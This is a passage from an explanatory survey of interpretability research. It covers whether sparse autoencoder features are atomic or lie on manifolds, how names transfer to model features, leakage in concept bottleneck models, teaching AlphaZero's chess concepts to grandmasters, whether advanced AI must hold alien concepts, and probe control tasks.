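One study tested whether features are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE), called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions and used about four to reconstruct each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke up into scientists, famous people, German things, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the meta-SAE's size, so some features of larger SAEs seem to be combinations of features found in smaller ones.

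Sparsity can lead a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn combinations of concepts as single features. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", are less basic but need only one active at a time.

These results are good evidence that enlarging an ordinary SAE does not by itself lead to atomic features, but weaker evidence that no atomic features exist. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions, and Leask and colleagues studied two models and no very large SAEs. They say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. The blue square example also assumes that all blue squares contain blue and square in the same proportion. If one has a blue strength of 1 and a square strength of 1, and a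 paler one has 0.5 and 1, their activation vectors point in different directions, and a single "blue square" feature can't rebuild both exactly.

### The atomic theory

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that atomic features exist and work out what SAEs should then find. They postulate a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the network's representation of every input is exactly a weighted sum of M fixed directions, with no negative weights and at most K positive ones. The directions must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property for combinations of up to 2K features, so that no such combination nearly cancels out.

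They prove that these features are unique if the strengths are *rich*. Strengths are rich if, for every choice of K features, the inputs that use only those features have strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all these inputs. Any other dictionary that represents every input exactly then needs at least K active features on some inputs, and at least 2K on some inputs if it has fewer than M features. A dictionary that matches the original in both size and sparsity must have the same features, possibly in a different order. Richness excludes "blue square" as a feature because, when blue and square vary separately, a dictionary of combinations would need a new feature for every proportion of the two.

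Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who looks out the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. With a tiny vocabulary, this person might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to mention a tree on its own, they would then have to combine "sidewalktree" with a second new word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary would then be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description would be longer, which favors keeping the ordinary words.

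A real SAE probably has far fewer than M features and never reconstructs exactly. For this case they prove the *recovery principle*, which says that a growing dictionary recovers atomic features roughly in order of how often they occur. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. A dictionary of size m whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers feature i whenever

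p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. The theorem assumes that the SAE allows K active features, that each feature sometimes occurs without any given other one, and that strengths vary over their whole range. The guarantee is modest. If frequencies fall off as 1/i², the number of features it covers grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large is only guaranteed twice as many. Simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share. Training also has to find a good dictionary, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features in full unless those features are extremely sparse.

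### Persistent features and returning parents

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained Top-k SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6 per cent of features (Gemini) and 69.4 per cent (Nemotron) had a match in all five larger SAEs, at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. Matching by firing strength instead gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts share the features common in both. Across pairs of SAEs trained on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched. Some of the collections overlapped, but this does not fully explain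 the matches, because the axes of greatest variation, found by principal component analysis (PCA), matched in at most 15 per cent of cases and usually in about 1 per cent.

The third prediction is that a general feature that seems to vanish through splitting in medium-sized SAEs should come back in large ones. Suppose a network has atomic features for *pet*, *cat* and *dog*. An SAE with only one feature for this family learns a blend of all three, which fires on every pet. With two features, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither fires on all pets. With three, it can learn *pet*, *cat* and *dog* separately. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words starting with "a" in the Gemini SAEs. The table gives the share of words on which the feature closest in direction to "starts with a" fires.

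| Size of SAE | Active features | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The largest SAE also has separate features for "ab", "ap" and the other prefixes. For word prefixes, places and biological species alike, both general and specific features matched their categories best, on average, at the two largest SAE sizes. The largest Gemini SAE contains chains of increasingly specific features, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane.

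It is less clear that size brought the general feature back. The largest SAE also had four times as many active features as the 2,048-feature SAE, and when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same number of active features, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. The persistence result is better supported, since it held when every SAE had 128 active features. But they use the largest SAE's features as stand-ins for atomic ones, so their experiments can't show whether an SAE ten times larger would split those too.

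A theorem in Dorrell (2026), *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, implies that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that fires only while another is active, so *labrador* and *dog* could not both be in it. This appears to contradict Peng and colleagues, but Dorrell studies the older penalty on the sum of strengths, while they fix the number of active features. In the earlier example with perpendicular directions p and c, tilting the specific feature halfway towards the general one, to c + ½p, lowers the total strength from 2 to about 1.62, so even a partial tilt reduces the older penalty. When the number of active features is fixed, a tilt has no benefit until the general feature can switch off completely. Peng and colleagues also assume that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, so switching the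 general feature off this way would require negative strengths on some inputs. That assumption is natural for topics but may fail for spelling, since "short" presumably starts with S to the same degree every time.

Dorrell also proves that, under the older penalty, widening the dictionary keeps splitting features until every direction in which data occur has its own feature. Endless splitting in such an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks atomic features.

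Widening the dictionary also can't isolate every concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when a group of ReLU features can fire together on exactly that set. This is possible only if no other input lies in the region that the concept's members enclose. If the activation vectors for cats lay between two clusters of dogs, no group of features could fire on all the dogs and none of the cats, however large the dictionary.

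### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts may not be divisible into single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently. So are dog breeds, if each has its own direction and no two occur together. A circle is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other.

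Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that involve counting forward through the week or the year. The researchers call such a curved shape a *manifold*, a term that covers curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

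An SAE can only add up straight directions, but it can approximate a circle by placing many directions around it. If only the nearest of n evenly spaced directions fires, the largest squared error on a circle of radius 1 is sin²(180°/n), which is 0.50 for four directions, 0.15 for eight and 0.02 for 24. Because each extra direction reduces the error a little, an SAE might keep dividing a common circle instead of learning rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that it could take up dozens of features before the loss stopped falling. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts, because a single manifold used most of the remaining features. However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the trained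 SAEs stopped dividing the shape early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real networks resemble.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It *captures* the manifold if one small group of features spans the space containing it and the same group fires at every point. It *tiles* the manifold if different features cover different stretches. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many features it took to reconstruct each manifold. Accuracy kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so the SAEs had not captured it. They had mostly tiled it with overlapping, partly redundant features, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. For calendar years, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the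 decade. Someone inspecting any one of these features would be unlikely to guess that together they encode a timeline.

Tiling could also explain some of the differences between seeds, since two runs may divide the same curve in different places. That would fit the earlier finding that the unstable features of GPT-2 span much the same subspace in every run. One remedy is to use a group of directions as the basic unit. The group switches on as a whole, and the strengths of its directions give a position on the manifold. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) develops this idea for image models, but *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) notes that making room for a concept in one group does not ensure that training puts it there.

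### What would decide between atoms and manifolds

The two accounts can both be right about different concepts. Bhalla and colleagues' model of a sum of manifolds reduces to the linear representation hypothesis when every manifold is a straight ray. A network could have atomic features for John Coltrane and hash browns, and a circle for the time of year. A circular arrangement also doesn't by itself refute the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues took the 366 dates of a leap year and twelve month-related features from their largest Gemini SAE. They applied PCA to the strengths of the twelve features, without their directions, and recovered a manifold of dates. A curve can therefore come from how separate features vary together, although the researchers picked these twelve by inspection.

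Two views conflict over what the unit of a continuous concept is. If the atomic theory applies to months, the units are the twelve features, one for each month, and every good dictionary that is large enough should contain them. If the unit is the circle that the months form, the twelve features are one way of dividing it, and other divisions would work equally well.

The number of dimensions such a concept occupies can help settle this. Suppose the vectors for the seven days lie in a space of only two or three dimensions. Any four directions in that space are linearly dependent, which the atomic postulate rules out whenever K is at least 2, so seven day features could not all be atomic. Three directions that surround a circle lying off the origin could satisfy the postulate, but infinitely many such triples exist, and none corresponds to particular days. The uniqueness theorem wouldn't determine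 which triple is correct, because the strengths of the three directions are tied together and so are not rich. If instead each day had its own nearly perpendicular direction, the seven vectors would spread over six dimensions around their average.

Bhalla and colleagues report that a few dimensions describe the manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B well. This favours treating the circle as the unit in that model, at least for days of the week. The tests of the atomic theory used other models, so the disagreement has not been settled on any single network.

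Larger SAEs offer another way to test whether concepts have a smallest unit. If months are atomic features, a larger SAE with enough active features should keep them, with directions that stay well apart. If the year is a circle, the larger SAE should also separate early March from late March, and neighbouring features should have cosines close to 1. For spelling, the evidence so far favours atomic features. Among the Gemini features for words starting with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072. But the number of active features doubled between those two SAEs, and first letters are about as discrete as any concept. Dates would be a harder test for the atomic theory, and the comparison would need the same number of active features at every size.

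## Human-interpretability: concepts people can name and concepts they must learn

A feature that reappears in every run and at every dictionary size may still mean nothing to the person looking at it. Whether it means anything depends partly on who that person is. An explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial" may be clear to a doctor but useless to a patient. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) therefore treat interpretability as a relation between a representation and a particular person.

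### Transferring a name

Suppose someone has a row of knobs, each controlling one thing they understand about a picture, such as the size or colour of an object, and can see the numbers in the machine's representation. If one number changes steadily as they turn the size knob and stays the same when they turn any other knob, they can call that number "size", applying the name of their own concept to the machine's.

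Marconato and colleagues call a representation *aligned* with a person's concepts G if each number M_j that is meant to be interpretable has the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j).

Here π(j) identifies the single concept that M_j depends on, and N_j is independent noise. Changing any other concept must not affect M_j. On average, μ_j must also either always rise or always fall as concept π(j) increases.

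They prove that dependence on a single concept is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment is stricter because it also requires the dimension to rise or fall steadily as the concept increases. For example, suppose a dimension depends only on size, but sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 give it the values 3, 1, 4 and 2. The dimension is perfectly disentangled, but someone who saw its value drop from 3 to 1 would not guess that the object had grown.

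Some identifiability theorems show that continuous factors can be recovered up to reordering and a continuous one-to-one transformation of each factor. The recovered factors meet both conditions, because a continuous one-to-one function of a single number always rises or always falls. But these are the factors that generated the data, and they may not be concepts that anyone has. For example, biological processes make an apple ripe, but most people who pick apples judge ripeness by redness.

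Requiring one number per concept is sometimes too strict. A machine might store an object's position as an angle and a distance, where a person thinks of left–right and up–down. Marconato and colleagues allow the name "position" to apply to the whole group of numbers, provided that the person can predict how the group will change. A group that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would fail this test. Some concepts also influence each other. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a change in temperature should also change the machine's number for colour.

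Alignment does not guarantee understanding, since a reader can still be confused or overloaded. It also only needs to cover the concepts that the explanations use. If explanations of ripeness mention only red, it doesn't matter whether the machine's blue matches the person's. A more practical difficulty is that it is hard to change one property of ordinary text on its own. An editor who makes a sentence more ironic usually changes several other things about it.

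### Concept bottleneck models

Engineers can also design a model to use named concepts from the start. A *concept bottleneck model*, introduced by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues in 2020, first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the general form. A concept encoder g turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a fixed list. The photograph might get 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "medium-sized". A label predictor f then turns the scores into an answer, in this case the bird's species.

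The label predictor is usually a weighted sum of concept scores, which makes its answer easy to trace. If "black wings" has a weight of 3 for crow, a score of 0.9 adds 2.7 to crow's total.

Training requires a species label for each photograph and a yes-or-no label for each concept. There are three common ways to use them:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from photographs, f learns to predict the species from the true concept labels, and the engineers join the two afterwards.
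- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising L = L_task + λL_concept, where λ sets how much concept errors count relative to wrong answers.

A person can correct the concept scores while the model is in use. If the encoder gives "black wings" a score of 0.2 but a birdwatcher can see that the wings are black, the birdwatcher can set the score to 1, and the label predictor computes the species again. A radiologist could likewise enter "bone spurs" before the model processes the X-ray. If the model uses its concepts as experts do, its answers should become more accurate as people supply more of the true values, a property researchers call *intervenability*.

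### How a score can encode the species

A bottleneck *leaks* if a concept's score carries information that does not belong to the concept. Suppose a model has only one concept, "has wings", and must tell sparrows from crows, which are equally common in its data. Both have wings, so a model that used only this concept would be right half the time. But the encoder could give every sparrow 0.51 and every crow 0.52. The label predictor could then compute

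1000 × (score − 0.515),

which is −5 for a sparrow and +5 for a crow. Converted into a probability of "crow", these become 0.7 and 99.3 per cent. The model now names nearly every bird correctly, and its concept accuracy is also perfect, because both scores round to "yes".

*Hard* concepts are scores rounded to yes or no, while *soft* concepts keep their decimals. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

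I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c the hard concept, ĉ the soft one and H the remaining uncertainty. Knowing that a bird has wings leaves one bit of uncertainty between two equally likely species. Knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. In steps of 0.01, the scores from 0.51 to 0.99 could encode 49 species.

Training on concept labels does little to stop this. The usual concept loss for a winged bird, −log(score), is lower for scores closer to 1, but 0.98 and 0.99 would separate the species just as well as 0.51 and 0.52. Scoring 0.98 instead of 0.99 adds only about 0.01 to the loss. Independent training prevents this code because its label predictor is trained with yes-or-no concept labels as input, so it doesn't learn to treat 0.51 and 0.52 differently.

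Because of leakage, correcting a concept score can make the model's prediction worse. Someone might read 0.51 as a sign of doubt and, seeing that the sparrow has wings, change the score to 1. The formula then gives 485, so the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to the sparrow being a crow.

The hidden information can also be about another concept rather than the answer, for instance if the score for a fringe varies with hair colour. Marconato and colleagues prove that alignment rules out both kinds, since an aligned number depends only on its own concept and noise. They also describe a case that decimals do not fully explain. An encoder learns shape and size from pictures in which every object is in the centre. Researchers then freeze it and show it objects near the edges. A classifier that receives only the shape and size scores can tell better than chance whether an object is nearer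 the top right or the bottom left corner. Position did not vary in the original pictures, so training never required the encoder to ignore it.

### Measuring leakage and paying to remove it

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes testing for leakage by retraining a model after giving each image the concept labels of another image. The labels then carry no information about the image or its class, so a bottleneck without leakage should do no better than guessing, or 10 per cent accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. A "label-free" model, which gets its concept scores from another network rather than human annotators, leaked strongly. A new design that models how concepts depend on each other showed no sign of leakage.

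*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar result on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the answer. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, and rounding them reduced it to near 50 per cent, as expected for uninformative concepts. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as when a branch hides half of a bird. The paper proposes making several predictions with different parts of the network randomly switched off, rounding each one and averaging the results. This removed the leakage and kept some of the uncertainty.

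Neither test gives a single score for a finished model with useful concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) propose one. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each ℓ, they train one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts. If the classifier trained on the scores does better, the difference counts as leakage, and the measure averages this leakage over all ℓ. The measure would rise if, for example, a model's score for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team on someone's shirt, which helps the model recognise men.

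In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed a leakage measure based on information theory and validated it mainly on synthetic data. They found that its stability varied with the classifier used to estimate it. Leakage figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

Removing leakage can make a model much less accurate. Rounding the wing score would cut the accuracy of the sparrow-and-crow model from nearly 100 per cent to 50. Espinosa Zarlenga also found, using real photographs of birds, that models that limit leakage, such as those trained independently, lost more accuracy than the others when the list of concepts was incomplete.

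Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, and proposes training models to answer well even after a person has set every concept to its true value. This would penalise the label predictor that labels a sparrow as a crow after its concepts are corrected. Models can also carry the extra information in unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores, where corrections don't erase it.

For someone who mainly wants accurate answers that improve with correction, this is a reasonable tradeoff. The argument goes too far, though, because an incomplete concept list doesn't have to make explanations incomplete. A model that applies a weighted sum to hard concepts computes its answer only from the displayed values. If its list is too short, it will make more mistakes, but anyone can see how it made them. A leaky model loses some of this transparency in exchange for accuracy.

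### Labels, a sufficient list and separate variation

Because expert labels for every concept in every image are expensive, many newer bottlenecks get labels from a vision-language model, a network trained to match pictures with text. A language model may also write the list of concepts. Debole and colleagues compared three such designs with expert annotations on three sets of images. The automatic labels could differ considerably from the experts' even when experts had written the descriptions, and models often gave correct answers from poor concepts. For instance, a model might correctly classify a man as male because it wrongly detected a necktie on him. Accuracy on the final task is therefore a poor guide to whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

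Another approach is to train an SAE and name its features afterwards. This removes the need for a list of concepts, but users can't choose the concepts in advance, and retraining with a different seed may well produce a partly different set.

Even with perfect labels, a list of concepts is inadequate if it omits something the task requires. Formally, the list must satisfy I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the answer Y. A list without "scales" fails this requirement when the task is to recognise reptiles. Experts can write a nearly sufficient list for a narrow task, but a list for predicting the next word of any text would have to cover nearly everything people write about.

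This is a serious obstacle to putting a bottleneck in a general-purpose language model. Research in 2025 and 2026 has used bottlenecks on a much smaller scale. In *Concept frustration*, for example, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) attached a bottleneck with two or three sentiment concepts to the activation vectors of the language model DeBERTa to detect sarcastic headlines. That task has only two possible answers, yes and no, whereas open-ended writing has no short list of possible answers, let alone of concepts.

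Finally, the concepts must be able to vary separately. If every black-winged bird in the training photographs also has a black tail, an encoder that uses only the tail will match all the "black wings" labels. Concepts that overlap in meaning can also make corrections unreliable. Anything black is also dark, so a person who changes "black" from 0 to 1 and leaves "dark" at 0 has described an impossible bird. That combination never appeared in the label predictor's training data, so its output may be arbitrary.

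### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A concept bottleneck contains only concepts that somebody thought to list. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap: through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not yet have and tried to teach people those concepts. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search uses the network to explore how the game might continue.

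They looked for concepts that motivate a plan. At a given position, let z_t⁺ be the network's activation vector t moves into the continuation that AlphaZero prefers, and let z_t⁻ be the vector t moves into a worse one. They searched for the direction v that minimises

‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t.

Some of the inequalities have to be strict, because otherwise v = 0 would be the solution. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries keeps v sparse. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. They also compared the preferred continuation with worse ones that branch off a few moves later, which leaves fewer directions that fit by chance.

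The researchers started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed in strength by a modest 75 rating points, so the concepts probably concern something AlphaZero learned late in training. After finding a direction, the researchers searched for other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and used these *prototypes* as examples of the concept.

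Two filters removed most of the candidate directions, which were of little use. The *teachability* filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The researchers chose a version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the best moves for a concept, which suggested that it had not yet learned the concept. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Students taught from prototypes improved much more than students taught from random positions in AlphaZero's games, and after 50 passes through a small set of examples they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

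The *novelty* filter compared human games with AlphaZero's. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and found the main axes of each set of activation vectors. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's axes reconstructed it better than the human axes, regardless of how many axes were used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

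Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and the concepts had no names. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

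| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One concept shows why AlphaZero's concepts were hard to name. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster studying it made a natural developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, the weakness allowed AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen for two lesser pieces, for a long-term advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of four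 puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterwards, and called part of AlphaZero's plan "not natural". Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces are familiar ideas, but even Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the two positions had in common.

The improvement is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group taught from random positions. Studying any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have prompted them to look for less obvious moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

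The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still suggestive.

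The study also tested a different kind of understanding from name transfer. The grandmasters may have started to use AlphaZero's concepts, but nobody tested whether they could explain the concepts to another player, which Freiesleben's definition of a human concept also requires.

### When a missing concept makes the known ones clash

Parisini and colleagues look for signs of a missing concept in the relations between known ones, whereas the chess researchers searched for new concepts directly. Their example is a traveller who knows only two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole, both measured parallel to the Earth's surface. Moving closer to one pole normally means moving away from the other. But if the traveller descends into the ocean, both distances shrink because they now run along a smaller sphere. Without the concept of depth, the two known concepts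 seem inconsistent. Parisini and colleagues call this *concept frustration*.

To detect it, they take the directions a and b of two known concepts from a bottleneck model, and an unnamed direction d from an SAE trained on the same activation vectors. The three are frustrated if

sign(sim(a, b)) ≠ sign(sim(a, d) × sim(b, d)).

For the traveller, the two distances have a negative similarity to each other. Depth also has a negative similarity to each distance, so the product on the right is positive and the signs disagree. The strength of the frustration is the size of that product, which would be 0.30 if the similarities to depth were −0.6 and −0.5. The concepts are in tension but don't logically contradict each other, since three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another if the correlations are moderate.

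The similarity measure is a cosine that gives more weight to directions that affect the answer. The weights come from training an ordinary classifier without a bottleneck and measuring how sensitive its prediction is to each direction on inputs where it is undecided. Plain cosines did not reliably detect frustration in the simulations.

They also derive how a missing concept affects the best accuracy that the known concepts allow. In the simplest case, there is one known concept K, normally distributed with variance 1, and one hidden concept H = ρK + E, where E is independent noise with variance 1. The answer is yes if K + H is positive. Someone who knows only K can be right with probability

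½ + arctan(|1 + ρ|)/π.

This is 81 per cent for ρ = 0.5, 75 per cent for ρ = 0 and 65 per cent for ρ = −0.5. The hidden concept has the same weight in the answer each time, but it tends to reinforce the known concept when ρ is positive and to cancel it when ρ is negative.

Frustration also lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models and their concept scores in 600 simulated datasets with more concepts. Ordinary classifiers did equally well whether the hidden concepts opposed or reinforced the known ones, so frustration had not simply made the task harder.

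The evidence from real data is weaker. One test used about 28,000 headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the withheld concept was the intensity of sentiment, which occurs with both. A second test used photographs of gulls and terns and withheld the wing pattern. In both tests, adding the withheld concept to the bottleneck reduced the frustration between the other two. But each result had a p-value of 0.0488, just under the customary 0.05, and came from ten training runs on overlapping data. The researchers had also chosen the withheld concepts because they fitted the pattern. A more convincing test would start from a frustrating SAE direction that nobody had named and find out whether it leads people to a concept they lacked, using SAEs from several seeds.

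### Whether capable learners must have concepts people can't grasp

The AlphaZero concepts were new to grandmasters but apparently learnable. Some people worry that much more capable systems will have concepts that nobody could learn. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives reasons to expect very unfamiliar concepts in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Turning this into the claim that a more capable learner *must* have concepts people can't grasp takes three premises:

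1. The world can be divided into concepts in many ways.
2. Beyond some level of ability, doing better requires concepts that people do not have.
3. People could not learn those concepts.

Goodman's *grue* and the rotated factors give good support to the premise that many divisions are possible, because both show that data alone don't determine a single set of concepts. But this applies to weak learners as much as to strong ones, so it gives no reason to expect concepts to become stranger as ability grows. Shared tasks may also push learners towards similar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could decode many human chess concepts from the network, although it was trained without any human games.

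*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results for another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. The paper describes this as a drift towards alien representations. The later layers could also be dropping information they no longer need for choosing a move, without forming alien concepts in its place.

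Greater ability plausibly requires new concepts in some areas, but this is doubtful in others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that perceptual concepts such as *dog* and *table* are less likely to change, because there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. It expects change mainly in physics and mathematics, where people have replaced their own concepts many times, and in concepts invented for a special purpose, like *pawn*. Even there, a learner can improve without new concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that superhuman play could come from computing power alone or from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge.

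Their evidence for new concepts is indirect. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while positions from human games spanned 7,857, a difference of about 5 per cent. Additional concepts would explain this, but familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations might too, and the queen sacrifice looks more like an unfamiliar combination.

The weakest premise is that people could not learn the new concepts, since lacking a concept is different from being unable to acquire it. In the essay's example, a modern physicist trying to explain electronics in the year 500 would have a very hard time, but people did eventually learn electronics. The grandmasters' results are also evidence against the premise, but weak evidence, because the teachability filter had already removed every candidate concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples,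 and because the grandmasters were among the best players in the world and still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

Some concepts may therefore be impossible for people to learn, or may take so long to learn that nobody could use them to check a system's decisions in time. But the argument doesn't show that greater ability makes such concepts inevitable. To estimate how common they are, researchers would have to teach people a random sample of a network's concepts, including those the student network failed to learn, and compare their results with those of people who studied random positions.

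## Descriptive accuracy: probes, explanation scores and random controls

Researchers attach a description to most of the concepts they find, such as "legal citations" for a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If this description is right, the feature will fire on citations in text that nobody has examined yet and stay at zero elsewhere. *Descriptive accuracy* is the extent to which such predictions come true. As with the refusal probe described earlier, an accurate description does not show that the network uses the concept.

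### Probes and control tasks

To probe for parts of speech, a researcher labels the words in many sentences, fits the probe to the words' activation vectors and measures its accuracy on other sentences. High accuracy could mean that the vectors encode grammar. But *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that the probe could also have memorised that "walk" is a verb, in which case it only needs to recognise the word.

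John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A *control task* gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might count as a preposition throughout. Knowing grammar is no help with these labels. The probe's selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

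One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) labelled 94.28 per cent of words correctly on the real task and 74.48 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 19.80 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than larger probes that labelled parts of speech about as accurately.

Low selectivity can come from the activation vectors rather than the probe. The vectors usually encode which word they belong to, and a probe that reads this accurately will do well on the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are also unlike language, because "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, which makes memorising the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels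 given the activation vectors, which also reflects how hard the concept is to extract.

A control is most informative when it tests for a shortcut the probe could take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled data. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

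### Probes on random networks

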